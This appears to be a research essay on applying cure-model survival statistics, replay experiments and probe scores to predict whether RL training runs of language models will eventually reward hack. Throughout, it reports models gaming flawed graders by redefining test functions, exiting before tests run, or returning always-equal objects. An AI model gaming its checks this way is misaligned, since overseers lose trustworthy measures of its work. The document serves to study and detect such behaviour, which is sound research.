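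A fading hazard is a more plausible explanation of a flat curve for training runs than for patients, because training runs start out alike. If the hazard does fade, no run is immune at the start, and some avoid reward hacking by luck until the risk has passed.

The cure formula can exactly describe the curve that a fading hazard produces, with 1 − p equal to the floor. So even a perfectly measured floor wouldn't show whether the runs that never hack had been different since step 10 or had just been lucky until step 1,000. This doesn't matter for estimating how many runs will ever hack, but it does for picking out the immune runs early, because under a fading hazard they wouldn't yet differ from the others.

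### What a horizon can reveal

A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it fits the available information. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues distinguish between identifying a cure fraction from a complete survival curve and identifying it from data collected before a study ends.

The statisticians Hanin and Huang worked out the conditions under which only one combination of p and S_u(t) can produce a given complete survival curve. Most of the common choices for S_u(t), including the Weibull, gamma and log-normal curves, meet these conditions. However, no experiment provides a complete curve. A researcher who assumes a Weibull curve for the susceptible runs can estimate p from the first 200 steps, but any conclusion about later steps depends on that assumption.

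The simplest estimate of p is the share of individuals who have had the event by the end of the study. Maller and Zhou showed in the 1990s that this estimate is reliable in large samples only if the study lasts at least as long as the latest possible event in a susceptible individual. Statisticians call this condition sufficient follow-up. For training runs, the horizon must be later than the last step at which any susceptible run could start reward hacking. Otherwise some clean runs may be immune and others slow, and the data can't separate them. More runs with the same horizon don't help, because even a thousand runs of 200 steps, which would measure S(200) very accurately, provide no data on later steps.

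*Bayesian Causal Machine Learning for Cure Models* (2026) points out that some assumption about the tail of the survival curve is necessary, because nobody observes an infinite survival time. The paper assumes a cutoff, after which anyone who has not had the event counts as cured. An experimenter could likewise count every run that has not reward hacked by step 2,000 as immune, but would need a reason to choose 2,000.

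Patients usually join a study at different times, so their follow-up differs in length when it closes, but runs of one recipe usually all stop at the same step. For such runs, the plateau lasts from the last onset to the horizon. In the ten-run example, the plateau lasts 80 steps, and follow-up is sufficient only if no susceptible run could hack after step 200. Under the gamma frailty model, follow-up is never sufficient, because a susceptible run could hack arbitrarily late.

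### Testing for sufficient follow-up

Maller and Zhou proposed a test based on the length of the plateau. If susceptible individuals were still having events when the study ended, the last event should come shortly before the end. The test measures the gap between the last event and the end of the study, then counts the events in a window of the same length that ends with the last event. With N events in the window and n individuals in the study, the statistic is

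(1 − N/n)^n

It estimates the probability of such a long gap if follow-up were insufficient. A value below 5% counts as evidence that follow-up was sufficient.

In the ten-run example, the gap is 80 steps, so the window covers steps 40 to 120 and includes all six onsets. The statistic is 0.4^10, or about 0.01%, so the example passes the test easily. With a horizon of 150, the gap would be only 30 steps and the window would include three onsets. The statistic would then be 0.7^10, or 2.8%, and the example would still pass.

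Suppose there is a second, slower route to the exploit. As before, six runs learn to redefine the test function. The other four never try this, but between steps 1,000 and 3,000 they learn to make the program exit before the tests run. All ten runs are therefore susceptible. The first 200 steps are unchanged, so the example still passes the test, but the conclusion that the four clean runs are immune is wrong.

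Something similar could have happened with the eight runs in which Wang and colleagues planted irrelevant features in the reward. Three had hacked by step 116. With a horizon of 200, the window would have included three onsets, and the statistic would have been (5/8)^8, or 2.3%. The experiment would have passed the test, although three of the five runs that were still clean later hacked. These runs had different features and datasets, so they weren't repeats of one recipe. But runs of one recipe could also split into fast and slow groups if they found different exploits.

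Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates*, point out that follow-up can be long enough for a population as a whole but too short for a group within it. Suppose half the susceptible runs hack by a route that takes 50 steps on average and the other half by one that takes 100, each with a constant hazard. By step 400, fewer than 1% of all susceptible runs are still clean, but 1.8% of the slower half are. Yuen and colleagues' test accounts for known groups, such as those in their example data from leukaemia patients, but an experimenter may not know which route a run will take until it hacks.

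### Correcting the test

The original test also gives too many false positives. Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, explain that the statistic only estimates a probability and varies from sample to sample. Researchers should therefore compare it with its own distribution instead of with 5%.

*Exact and Asymptotic Tests for Sufficient Followup in Censored Survival Data* (Maller, Resnick and Shemehsavar, 2021) derives the distribution of the number of events in the window, excluding the last event. In large samples with insufficient follow-up, the probability of k or more events is (3/4)^k. The ten-run example has five, which gives 24%, so it no longer passes. Passing at the 5% level takes about ten events before the last one, which ten runs can't produce.

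They illustrated the correction with 4,248 patients who had one type of brain cancer. The curve suggested that 32% were cured, and it was flat for the last 68 months. But only three deaths fell in the window, which gives a probability of 42%, so they concluded that follow-up was insufficient. A group of 54,375 patients with other types of brain cancer had 13 deaths in the window and passed, although its plateau was short.

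The 3/4 assumes that patients' follow-up ends at different times, with fewer and fewer observed towards the end. If every run stops at the same step, the same reasoning gives (1/2)^k. The ten-run example then has a probability of 3% and passes again. A simpler calculation shows why. If six onsets were equally likely to fall anywhere in 200 steps, all six would fall in the first 120 only 4.7% of the time.

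So the example provides some evidence that onsets had become less frequent by step 200, but it can't show that they had stopped for good. Frailty and a second route would both lower the rate of onsets, so passing the test rules out neither.

The corrected test still has more false positives than it should. In *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2023), samples of 400 to 1,800 simulated individuals with insufficient follow-up passed 8.5% to 21.4% of the time, instead of 5%. The rate was highest when follow-up was longest, but those errors hardly matter, because only about 3% of susceptible individuals would have had their event after the study ended. With the shortest follow-up, 21% would have had their event after the study ended, and samples still passed 8.5% to 11.4% of the time.

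The original test has failed on data from real patients. In a 2024 preprint of their paper, Yuen and Musta used records of 1,233 women with breast cancer to check what each test would have shown if the study had ended earlier. With a cutoff at 320 months, the original statistic was 1.8%, so follow-up appeared to be sufficient. But patients went on dying of the disease until month 341. With a cutoff at 340 months, the statistic was 99.9%. The corrected test did not show sufficient follow-up at any cutoff.

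### Accepting a small remainder

Yuen and Musta argue that strictly sufficient follow-up is unrealistic, since a relapse after 20 years is rare but not impossible. They propose "practically sufficient" follow-up instead, where at most a small share of susceptible individuals, such as 1%, have the event after the study ends. This standard also suits developers better, because a few runs that start hacking late would barely change an estimate of how many runs hack.

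Their test assumes that late events don't become more frequent over time, and the user must choose a time after which events are practically impossible. The test then estimates how often events are still occurring at the end of the study. If that rate is low enough, fewer than 1% of susceptible individuals can have their event between the end of the study and the chosen time.

The ten-run example shows how much data this requires. Suppose 60% of runs are susceptible and no run hacks after step 2,000. For at most 1% of the susceptible runs to hack between steps 200 and 2,000, onsets at step 200 must be rarer than one per 300,000 steps of training, counted across all runs. The plateau in the example covers only 800 such steps, 80 for each of ten runs. A slow second route would also violate the assumption that onsets don't become more frequent again.

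The choice of the latest possible time can determine the result. In the breast cancer data with all 347 months of follow-up, Yuen and Musta tested whether at most 2.5% of susceptible patients would die of the disease later. When they assumed that such deaths were practically impossible after 30 years, the p-value was 0.007, so follow-up was sufficient. When they assumed 40 years, it was 0.931. Doctors can use decades of records to choose between 30 and 40 years, but no comparable records exist for reward hacking.

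RECeUS, a method by Selukar and Othus, also tolerates a small remainder. As Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe it, the researcher fits several kinds of survival curve, with and without a cured group, and compares them by AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. If a cure model scores best, it must meet two further conditions. The estimated cured fraction must be above 2.5%, and S_u divided by S must be below 5% at the end of the study, to ensure that susceptible individuals are rare among those still without an event.

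Mudunkotuwa and colleagues apply the method to 261 leukaemia patients with up to 7.3 years of follow-up. A Weibull cure model has the best score, 21 points better than the best model without a cured group. It estimates a cured fraction of 32%, and the ratio is only 0.6%, so the data meet both conditions. The corrected test, with 19 events in its window, leads to the same conclusion.

The ten-run example would also meet the RECeUS conditions. A Weibull cure model scores about 9 points better than an ordinary Weibull curve and about 7 better than a log-logistic curve. The cure model estimates that 40% of runs are immune and that practically none of the susceptible runs are still clean at step 200. The log-logistic curve is a gamma frailty curve with a = 1 and a common hazard that rises over time, so RECeUS does compare immunity with one version of slowness.

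But the estimate of S_u comes from six onsets, all between steps 70 and 120. A curve fitted to them falls almost to zero by step 200, whatever the other four runs would have done later. The same problem affects calculations of how long a study should last. *A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-up Time* (Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues, 2026) uses a fitted cure model to find when the remaining share of susceptible individuals falls below a chosen tolerance. With the Weibull curve from the ten-run example, that share falls below 1% at step 129. This would suggest that a horizon of 200 steps is easily long enough, which would be badly wrong if there were a second route that led to hacking later.

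### Extrapolating from the end of the curve

Other methods try to correct for insufficient follow-up by estimating how much further the curve will fall. They use extreme value theory, the statistics of the tails of distributions. *Cure rate estimation with insufficient follow-up* (Ibi and Omori, 2026) describes one such method and proposes a variant. The method compares how far the curve fell in two successive intervals near the end of the study, where the later interval is longer by a fixed factor.

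If the curve fell by D in the later interval and by r times as much in the earlier one, and future drops keep shrinking by the same factor, the remaining drops add up to

D/r + D/r² + D/r³ + … = D/(r − 1)

The method subtracts this total from the height of the curve at the end of the study. On an exact gamma frailty curve with a = 2, it would correctly put the floor at zero. But it depends on measuring small drops near the end of the curve. In the ten-run example the curve doesn't fall at all after step 120, so D is zero for every interval the method normally uses, and the estimated floor stays at the uncorrected 40%.

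Ibi and Omori tested both versions on simulated patients, 20% of whom were cured. When about 2% of the susceptible patients had still not had the event by the end of follow-up, the uncorrected estimate of the cured share was 21.5%, and the corrections lowered it to 20.2% and 20.7%. When 22% had not, the uncorrected estimate was 37.9%, and the corrections lowered it only to 34.2% and 36.2%. The corrections therefore work when follow-up is nearly long enough but fail when it is far too short, which is when they would be most useful.

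The three methods also give different estimates on real data. For 312 patients with a liver disease, the estimated cured fraction was 34% without a correction and 22% or 29% with one, depending on which correction was used.

Xie and colleagues used extrapolation to build a test that starts from the opposite assumption, that follow-up was sufficient, and tries to reject it. Small samples often pass this test even when follow-up was too short, because they rarely provide enough evidence to reject the assumption. In one simulation, 30% of individuals were immune and 13.5% of the susceptible ones would have had their event after the longest possible follow-up. The test detected the insufficient follow-up in 20% of samples of 400 and 70% of samples of 1,800.

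### When doctors waited longer

Medical researchers can sometimes check a cure model by following patients for longer. In *Bias in Mean Survival From Fitting Cure Models With Limited Follow-Up*, Othus, Bansal and colleagues (2020) fitted mixture cure models to early data from each of six leukaemia trials run by SWOG, an American cancer research network, and again to data with three to ten more years of follow-up. According to Mudunkotuwa and colleagues, the early estimates of average survival could differ meaningfully from the later ones, in an unpredictable direction. The early estimates were higher in four of the six trials.

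Insufficient follow-up makes the uncorrected estimate of the cured fraction too high, so errors in both directions suggest other problems too. The fitted curve may have had the wrong shape, for example. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite two more studies, by Grant and colleagues and by Kearns and colleagues, which found that estimates from short follow-up can be far from later ones and that the wrong type of curve makes extrapolation worse. Kearns and colleagues' study, *The Extrapolation Performance of Survival Models for Data With a Cure Fraction*, used data simulated from a Weibull cure model, so a cured group really existed, which nobody can assume for training runs.

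Shorter follow-up can even make a cure model look more convincing. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues examined 48 transplant patients with up to 1.6 years of follow-up and found little visual evidence of a cured group. When they cut the data off at one year, both the curve and the statistical checks supported a cure model. The trial had actively monitored patients only for the first year, so the later data may have been of different quality. An early cutoff isn't always misleading. When they cut their 261-patient leukaemia trial to one year, the plateau disappeared, and the remaining data wouldn't have suggested a cure model.

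Researchers can check how much their conclusion depends on the cutoff. *Treatment of Follicular Lymphoma With CHOP and Anti-CD20 Therapy* analyzed a trial with 15 years of follow-up, and repeated its estimate with several earlier cutoffs and with artificially raised event rates at late times. Experimenters can do the same with training runs without more training, because they already have the data for every earlier step. If their conclusion changes when they move the cutoff from step 200 back to step 150, they probably shouldn't trust it at step 2,000.

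### What ten runs can show

Statisticians developed these methods using far larger samples than most people who study reward hacking have. Yuen and Musta used simulated samples of 250 to 1,000, and Xie and colleagues used 400 to 1,800. Maller and colleagues' smallest simulated samples had 50 individuals, and the distribution of their statistic was still irregular at that size. Experiments on hacking often have three to ten runs per recipe.

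With so few runs, even the share that hack by the horizon is uncertain. If four of ten runs are clean at the horizon, the true share of clean runs could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. If two of five are clean, the range is 5% to 85%. This uncertainty exists even before considering what happens after the horizon, and no test for sufficient follow-up can reduce it.

Continuing the clean runs is more informative than applying a more sophisticated test to the same data. If one of them later hacks, that run was susceptible. If none does, the result sets only a loose upper limit on the probability that a clean run hacks during the extension. That limit is 53% with four clean runs and 78% with two. Getting it below 5% would take 59 clean runs that all stayed clean.

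The more the runs differ, the longer the extension needs to be. To rule out gamma frailty in the ten-run example, with at most a 5% chance that all four clean runs stay clean by luck, the experimenter would have to continue to about step 570 if a = 1, step 1,030 if a = 2, and step 8,500 if a = 5.

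## Whether the runs that have not hacked differ from those that have

Continuing a run that hasn't hacked is a slow way to learn about it, because each extra step shows only that the run didn't hack in that step. An experimenter can also save the run's complete state at any step as a checkpoint, then examine or copy it. If some runs are immune, or are less likely to hack than others, something in their checkpoints must be different.

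The simplest check is to sample answers from a clean checkpoint without training it. For the four runs on easy problems that Wong, Engels and Nanda continued to step 800, this would show whether training had made the exploit rarer, which can't be read from the survival curve. To learn whether training would amplify the exploit once the policy had sampled it, the experimenter also has to resume training.

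### Seeds that split runs into two groups

Chance can divide training runs of the same design into two distinct groups, although the best evidence comes from outside reinforcement learning. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many language models that differed only in random seed, and measured how well each had learned a skill. On each of the four tasks, the scores had two peaks in some settings.

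| Task | Seeds per setting | Length of training | Typical split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding longer numbers than any in training | 200 | Up to 30,000 steps | Low accuracy or high accuracy |
| Counting further than in training | 250 | Up to 10,000 steps | About a quarter fail in the most divided setting |
| Answering multiple-choice questions | 80 | 2 passes through the data | Near 0%, or 25% and above |
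| Turning statements into questions | 80 | 600,000 steps | 0% or 100% |

For the multiple-choice task, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small trained model, reset its last layers to random values and trained it again on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored near 0% because they didn't give answers in a valid format. At 10% the models split into two groups, and above 20% all of them did about as well as guessing or better. For a given mixture, the random seed determined which models succeeded.

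The grammar task resembles an exploit that earns the same reward as honest work. The models learned to turn statements into questions, and their training examples fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front of the sentence, and the wrong one moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Both rules give perfect answers on the training examples, so training never penalises a model for learning the wrong one. On new sentences where the rules disagree, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70% instead, so the split also depends on model size.

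Zhao and colleagues don't report training the failing models for longer. Every run had a fixed length, and the learning rate fell during training, so some of the failing models could have succeeded with more time. The seeds also changed the models' initial parameters, whereas reinforcement learning runs that share a recipe start from the same parameters.

In a study of Pythia, a family of small language models with checkpoints from throughout training, some runs that at first failed a task learned it with longer training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave the models a string followed by the same string without its last word or symbol, and tested whether they could complete it. They used ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At the two largest sizes, all ten seeds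 had learned the task by the end of training at step 143,000, but at different times, so a comparison partway through would have shown some succeeding and others failing. At smaller sizes, some seeds still couldn't do the task at the last step, and it is unknown whether they would have learned it with more training.

Baherwani and colleagues also examined checkpoints from just before a model learned a task. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then suddenly jumped, so the model's answers showed almost no sign of the jump beforehand. The earlier checkpoint was missing mostly the right attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. Copying the patterns of up to 16 attention heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement. In a separate experiment on an artificial task, models made no progress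 in 10,000 steps, but learned almost immediately when the researchers biased their attention towards the right positions. So a model that appears unable to do something may be missing only one component.

Late success is probably more likely in this kind of training than in reinforcement learning. Pythia models learn by predicting text, and every example pushes them towards the right next word, even if they would never have produced it. Reinforcement learning can't push a policy towards an exploit until the policy samples one.

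### Copying a run that has not hacked

The replay test uses copies to find out why a run stayed clean. The experimenter takes several checkpoints from the run, makes many copies of each, and continues the copies with new sampling seeds. The three simplest explanations predict different results:

| Why the run stayed clean | Copies from early checkpoints | Copies from late checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
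| Luck | Hack as often as other runs that had lasted as long | Hack as often as other runs that had lasted as long |
| Immunity from the start | None hack | None hack |
| Immunity acquired during training | Some or most hack | None hack |

If a training recipe sometimes leads to hacking, it is hard to see how any of its runs could be immune from the start. All the runs begin with the same model, so copying a clean run (one that has not hacked) at step 0 is the same as starting a new run. If 60% of runs hack, about 60% of those copies should hack too. The copies could all stay clean only if they inherited something else from the original run, such as the order of problems set by its seed. Replaying the run with the same order and with new orders would show whether the order was responsible.

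The number of copies needed depends on how often they would hack if only luck separated the clean runs from those that hacked. If 60% would hack, five copies are enough, because all five would stay clean only 1% of the time. If only 10% would hack, it takes 29 copies to get that chance below 5%. Even 100 clean copies would be consistent with up to 3% of copies hacking over the replayed steps. Replays can't prove that a run's hazard is exactly zero, but they can measure it far more precisely than continuing the run once.

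Replays can also distinguish frailty from a hazard that fades equally in every run, which a survival curve can't do. In the ten-run example, 40% of runs were clean at step 200, and under gamma frailty with a = 2, about 26% of those would hack by step 400. If every clean run had the same hazard, about 26% of each run's copies would hack. Under frailty, a run's copies would share its hazard, so the percentage would differ between runs. It would be about 17% for a typical clean run, more than two thirds for runs in the most susceptible tenth of clean runs, and less than 1% for those in the least susceptible tenth.

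The test also needs copies of runs that did hack, made before the hacking began. Suppose 90% of the step-50 copies of those runs go on to hack, but only 30% of the step-50 copies of the clean runs do. Then the two groups already differed by step 50, before the difference was visible in their behaviour.

The learning rate schedule and the length of the replays could each produce a false result. If the learning rate falls to zero during training, late copies may stay clean only because they can barely learn. Biologists and computer scientists use similar tests to study evolution, and Escondo and Ferguson note in *Summarizing Populations* that computational experiments usually end every replay at the same total number of generations. Ending training runs this way would give late copies less time to hack than early ones, so a constant hazard could look like acquired immunity. Continuing every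 copy for the same number of additional steps avoids this problem.

Escondo and Ferguson also tested how much of a population to copy when restarting it. They simulated populations of 1,000 simple organisms, restarted each population 100 times from each of its first 25 generations, and counted how often it evolved the best possible organism. Restarting with copies of only the most common organism underestimated the success rates found by restarting the whole population. For a training run, the equivalent of the whole population is a checkpoint that includes the training algorithm's internal state as well as the model's parameters.

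### Branching experiments in reinforcement learning

No published study seems to have replayed runs that have not hacked in an exploitable environment. Feng and colleagues ran ten continuations from one checkpoint, and their results suggest that luck after a checkpoint can matter a lot, but they studied admissions of failure rather than hacking.

In the closest experiment on hacking, Beigi, Jin and Huang (*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with a flawed grader. The model could fool the grader in three ways, one of which was to return an object that counts as equal to anything it is compared with. At about step 180, when 40% of the model's answers were hacks, they copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards.

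In one copy, an accurate grader reduced hacking to 3%. After 80 steps, Beigi and colleagues brought back the flawed grader, and the hack rate reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original training. The copy became this susceptible by hacking earlier, so runs that have never hacked may not be as susceptible. But the experiment shows that two policies with similarly low hack rates can differ greatly in how likely they are to start hacking.

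### A replay with bacteria

The fullest example of a replay comes from biology. In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Researchers in this long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) move 1% of each population to fresh medium every day, and every 500 generations they freeze samples that they can later revive. The medium contains a little glucose, which the bacteria live on, and about twelve times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. Citrate is somewhat like an exploit, because it was a large reward present from the start that none of the populations could use at first.

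After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved a weak ability to use citrate. Shortly after generation 33,000, bacteria that used it much better took over most of the population, which grew to several times its former size.

Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, considers two explanations for why this took so long and happened only once. The change may have required an extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, or it may have depended on earlier mutations that this population had happened to accumulate. For training runs, the first explanation corresponds to a tiny hazard that all runs share, and the second to a hazard that depends on each run's history.

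Continuing the experiment has not settled whether the first population to use citrate was different from the others or just lucky. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that no more citrate users have appeared in another 20 years. According to LTEE's *80,000 Generations*, the other eleven populations still couldn't use citrate when they reached 80,000 generations in August 2024. That makes one event in about 900,000 generations, counting each of the twelve populations until it evolved the ability or observation ended. If every population had that same constant chance per generation, all eleven would fail to evolve the ability between generations 31,500 and 80,000 about 56% of the time. The absence of a second case is therefore about what we would expect if the first population was just lucky.

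In 2008, Blount, Borland and Lenski reported a more informative test. They revived bacteria from different points in the successful population's history and looked for new citrate users among their descendants. According to Blount, they found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations. The ancestral result puts the chance of evolving citrate use below about one in 2.8 trillion per cell. Clones from later generations were significantly more likely to evolve the ability.

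Under the rare-mutation explanation, early and late clones should have succeeded equally often. They did not, so the replays are good evidence that the population's history mattered. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) adds that no clone from before generation 20,000 succeeded, and that later clones rarely did, even after months of evolution. So luck still mattered a great deal after the population had become susceptible.

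The population became more susceptible over time, whereas lock-in would make a training run less susceptible. Either could happen in training. A clean run might gradually learn skills that an exploit requires. Late copies would then hack more often than early ones, which none of the three simple explanations predicts.

Leon and colleagues found that the bacteria's susceptibility had also gone down for a while. They took the genetic change that first allowed weak citrate use and inserted it into bacteria from different points in the population's history. It gave the ancestor an advantage of about 1%, and the strain in which it eventually evolved an advantage of about 2.4%. But it was harmful in 11 of 23 other strains, mostly from intermediate times, and in five of these it reduced competitive fitness by more than 20%. A citrate user that arose in one of these strains would have died out. Later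 mutations removed the disadvantage.

A replay from one of those intermediate strains could have made the population look permanently immune when it was only temporarily so. A training run could mislead in the same way if copies from step 400 did not hack for another 400 steps, but further training would have made the policy susceptible again. Replaying from a single checkpoint does not guard against this mistake, and replaying from several helps only partly, since the policy might become susceptible after the last one.

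According to Leon and colleagues, the slight early advantage didn't help because the bacteria were still rapidly improving at using glucose, and those with larger improvements outcompeted the first weak citrate users. Citrate use had a better chance of spreading after this progress slowed. In Prime Intellect's experiments, competition from the visible task similarly delayed hacking. In both cases, a behaviour with a small advantage spreads more easily when fewer other improvements remain.

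The experiment is still running, so another population may yet evolve citrate use. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the experiment is back at Michigan State University after 7,000 generations in Texas.

### Estimating exploits too rare to count

Replays take a lot of compute when the hazard is low, because most copies will not hack. Instead, one can estimate how likely a policy is to use an exploit while it still does so too rarely to count directly. EleutherAI tried this with importance sampling, which samples a rare event more often than it would normally occur and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

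EleutherAI started the model's reasoning with a few words that might lead to an exploit, and let the model write the rest. To find such openings, it fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning, then had this "donor" model write reasoning of its own. The estimate is

P(exploit) ≈ average of E · p(y)/q(y)

where y is the opening, p(y) is the probability that the original model would write it, q(y) is the probability that the donor would, and E is 1 if the finished answer is an exploit and 0 otherwise. Suppose the openings are a thousand times less likely in the original model than in the donor, and 20% of them lead to exploits. The estimate is then 0.2 × 0.001, or 0.02%.

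EleutherAI tested the method on GPT-OSS 20B as it learned to exploit flawed graders, and compared the estimates with the exploits it counted in ordinary samples. These are some of the results, expressed as exploits per million answers:

| Checkpoint | Estimated | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 |
| 6 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 |
| 100 | 1,100,000 | 440,000 |

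At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were between about 60 and 100,000 times too low. By checkpoint 100, the estimate was too high, with a probability above 1, which is impossible. The counts at the first checkpoint are also uncertain because they come from only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but this can't explain such a large gap.

Underestimating the exploit rate is more dangerous than overestimating it when judging whether a run is immune. By the estimate at checkpoint 1, the policy would have almost no chance of sampling an exploit in a run with 100,000 rollouts, but at the counted rate it would sample about 29.

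The method missed most early exploits because they looked accidental, whereas the openings that EleutherAI inserted led the model to exploit the grader deliberately. EleutherAI searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of exploits had no such word in the reasoning, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. For four more complicated kinds of exploit that appeared only later, the estimate was close to the actual count at the first checkpoint where any occurred, though the results were noisy.

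The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the trend to predict whether a model would eventually use each kind of exploit in more than 10% of its answers. It measured the accuracy of these predictions by AUC, the probability that a case where the model learned the exploit gets a higher score than one where it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.90 using checkpoints up to about step 5 and 1.00 using those up to about step 14. With openings written by Claude, the AUC was much lower, at 0.27 and then 0.52.

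But this was an easy test. There were only 16 cases, and most of the ten without exploits came from models that EleutherAI hadn't trained to exploit anything. EleutherAI also used supervised fine-tuning, partly because it gave a more predictable learning curve than reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of exploits whether or not it would have produced them itself. In a reinforcement learning run, the trend could stay flat until the policy happened to sample a few successful exploits, giving little warning.

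### Testing whether a model recognises the exploit

Beigi and colleagues tested what a model had learned about its grader before it used that knowledge to hack. They call this learned ability PRIME. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that fooled the flawed grader without solving the problem, and asked whether each program was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and what the grader failed to check. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions.

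On average across runs, the score passed 0.35 at about step 124. Sustained hacking, which Beigi and colleagues define as a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began about 40 steps later. When the score was about 0.55, sustained hacking was within about 20 steps, whereas at 0.15 it was more than 60 steps away.

The PRIME score also provided information about later hacking that the current hack rate didn't. Beigi and colleagues examined 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began. Among those with a hack rate below 5%, the average rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high. The high-scoring group therefore went on to hack more, on average, than low-scoring checkpoints that were already hacking 15–30% of the time, which averaged 25% after 20 steps.

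The copy that Beigi and colleagues trained with an accurate grader fits this pattern. Its hack rate fell to 3%, but its PRIME score stayed at about 0.73, and it quickly resumed hacking when the flawed grader returned. Another copy received random rewards, and its score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 over 70 steps. This suggests that a policy can also lose the ability the score measures, and a developer couldn't detect that loss from the hack rate alone.

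These results are stronger evidence that the score predicts when a run will start hacking than that it predicts whether the run will ever hack. If all runs of a recipe start hacking at about the same time, anything that rises steadily during training will predict onset, including the step number. Beigi and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar hack rates, but those checkpoints could come from different steps. To test whether the score identifies immune runs, an experimenter would have to compare runs of one recipe at the same step, then check whether the low-scoring runs later hacked.

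A model with a low score might also start hacking by accident. Around step 40, Beigi and colleagues' model defended 82% of the fixed hacks as correct solutions, but only 14% by step 200. Together with EleutherAI's accidental exploits, this suggests that a model can produce hacks before it recognises them as such. Reinforcement could amplify these hacks, like the rare early ones in the `run_tests()` experiments, even if the model couldn't explain why the grader accepted them.

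## How far short runs can predict longer ones

Developers deciding whether to start a long run will usually have a few short test runs and a count of how many hacked. They will rarely have replayed checkpoints or probe scores. Suppose ten runs of a recipe last 200 steps each, none hacks, and the developer plans one run of 20,000 steps. The tests cover only the first 1% of the planned run's length.

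### What ten clean runs rule out

If H is the cumulative hazard at step 200, the probability that none of the ten runs has hacked by then is exp(−10H). This probability falls to 5% when H is about 0.3, so that is the 95% upper bound on H. At that bound, 26% of runs would hack by step 200.

Engineers do the same calculation for parts that must not break. *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing Attribute and Variables Demonstration Test Planning* (2023) gives the formula R = α^(1/n), where n is the number of units tested, all of which must survive the whole test, R is the reliability demonstrated, and 1 − α is the confidence. If ten units survive, the test demonstrates 74% reliability with 95% confidence, but only for the length of the test.

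The developer has to assume a shape for H(t) to say anything about step 20,000. A common choice is the Weibull curve, in which H(t) is proportional to t^k. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) uses it for items that have to work continuously for long periods. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Extending the bound from step 200 to step 20,000 multiplies it by 100^k.

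| Growth of H(t) after step 200 | Upper bound on H(20,000) from ten clean runs | Clean 200-step runs needed to limit the long run's risk to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 59 |
| k = 0.5 | 3 | 585 |
| k = 1 | 30 | 5,841 |
| k = 3 | 300,000 | 58 million |

These are upper bounds rather than forecasts, and the true hazard could be zero. But a cumulative hazard of 3 means a 95% chance of hacking, so ten clean runs give no assurance for any of the three values of k.

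A 5% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.051. The upper bound on this hazard from one clean run is 3.0, about 58 times as much. Under a constant hazard, the developer needs clean training totaling about 58 times the length of the planned run, or 1.17 million steps. In the Qwen3-4B runs of Deng and colleagues, 200 steps took about 50 GPU-hours. At that rate, the tests would take roughly 300,000 GPU-hours, while the planned run would take 5,000.

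### More runs or longer runs

The same formula shows how the number of runs trades off against their length. If H(t) = c·t^k, then n clean runs of length L have probability exp(−n·c·L^k). Making a run ten times longer multiplies its part of the exponent by 10^k, so one clean long run gives as much evidence as about 3 clean short runs if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 1, and 1,000 if k is 3.

Suppose the developer had spent the same 2,000 steps on a single run, and it had stayed clean. The bound on H(20,000) would be 9.5 instead of 3 for k = 0.5, still 30 for k = 1, and 3,000 instead of 300,000 for k = 3. For the same number of steps, several short runs therefore give a tighter bound than one long run if the hazard falls over time, and a looser one if it rises.

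The hazard probably rises early in training, because a run usually has to sample and reinforce an exploit several times before hacking takes off. If a run needs three rewarded samples, and these arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of reaching three by step t is about (λt)³/6 while that number is small. This is the case k = 3. Ten clean runs are then compatible with an average of about 1.8 rewarded exploits per run. At the same rate, a run 100 times as long would average about 180.

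The growth can be even steeper. The runs without a countermeasure in *Steering RL Training* learned the exploit after roughly 80 to 100 steps. A Weibull curve with k = 3 and a median of 90 steps would put fewer than a quarter of onsets in that window, so k would have to be much larger to fit these runs. If ten runs of that recipe had been stopped at step 60, all ten could easily have been clean, but all ten would probably have hacked within another 40 or 50 steps.

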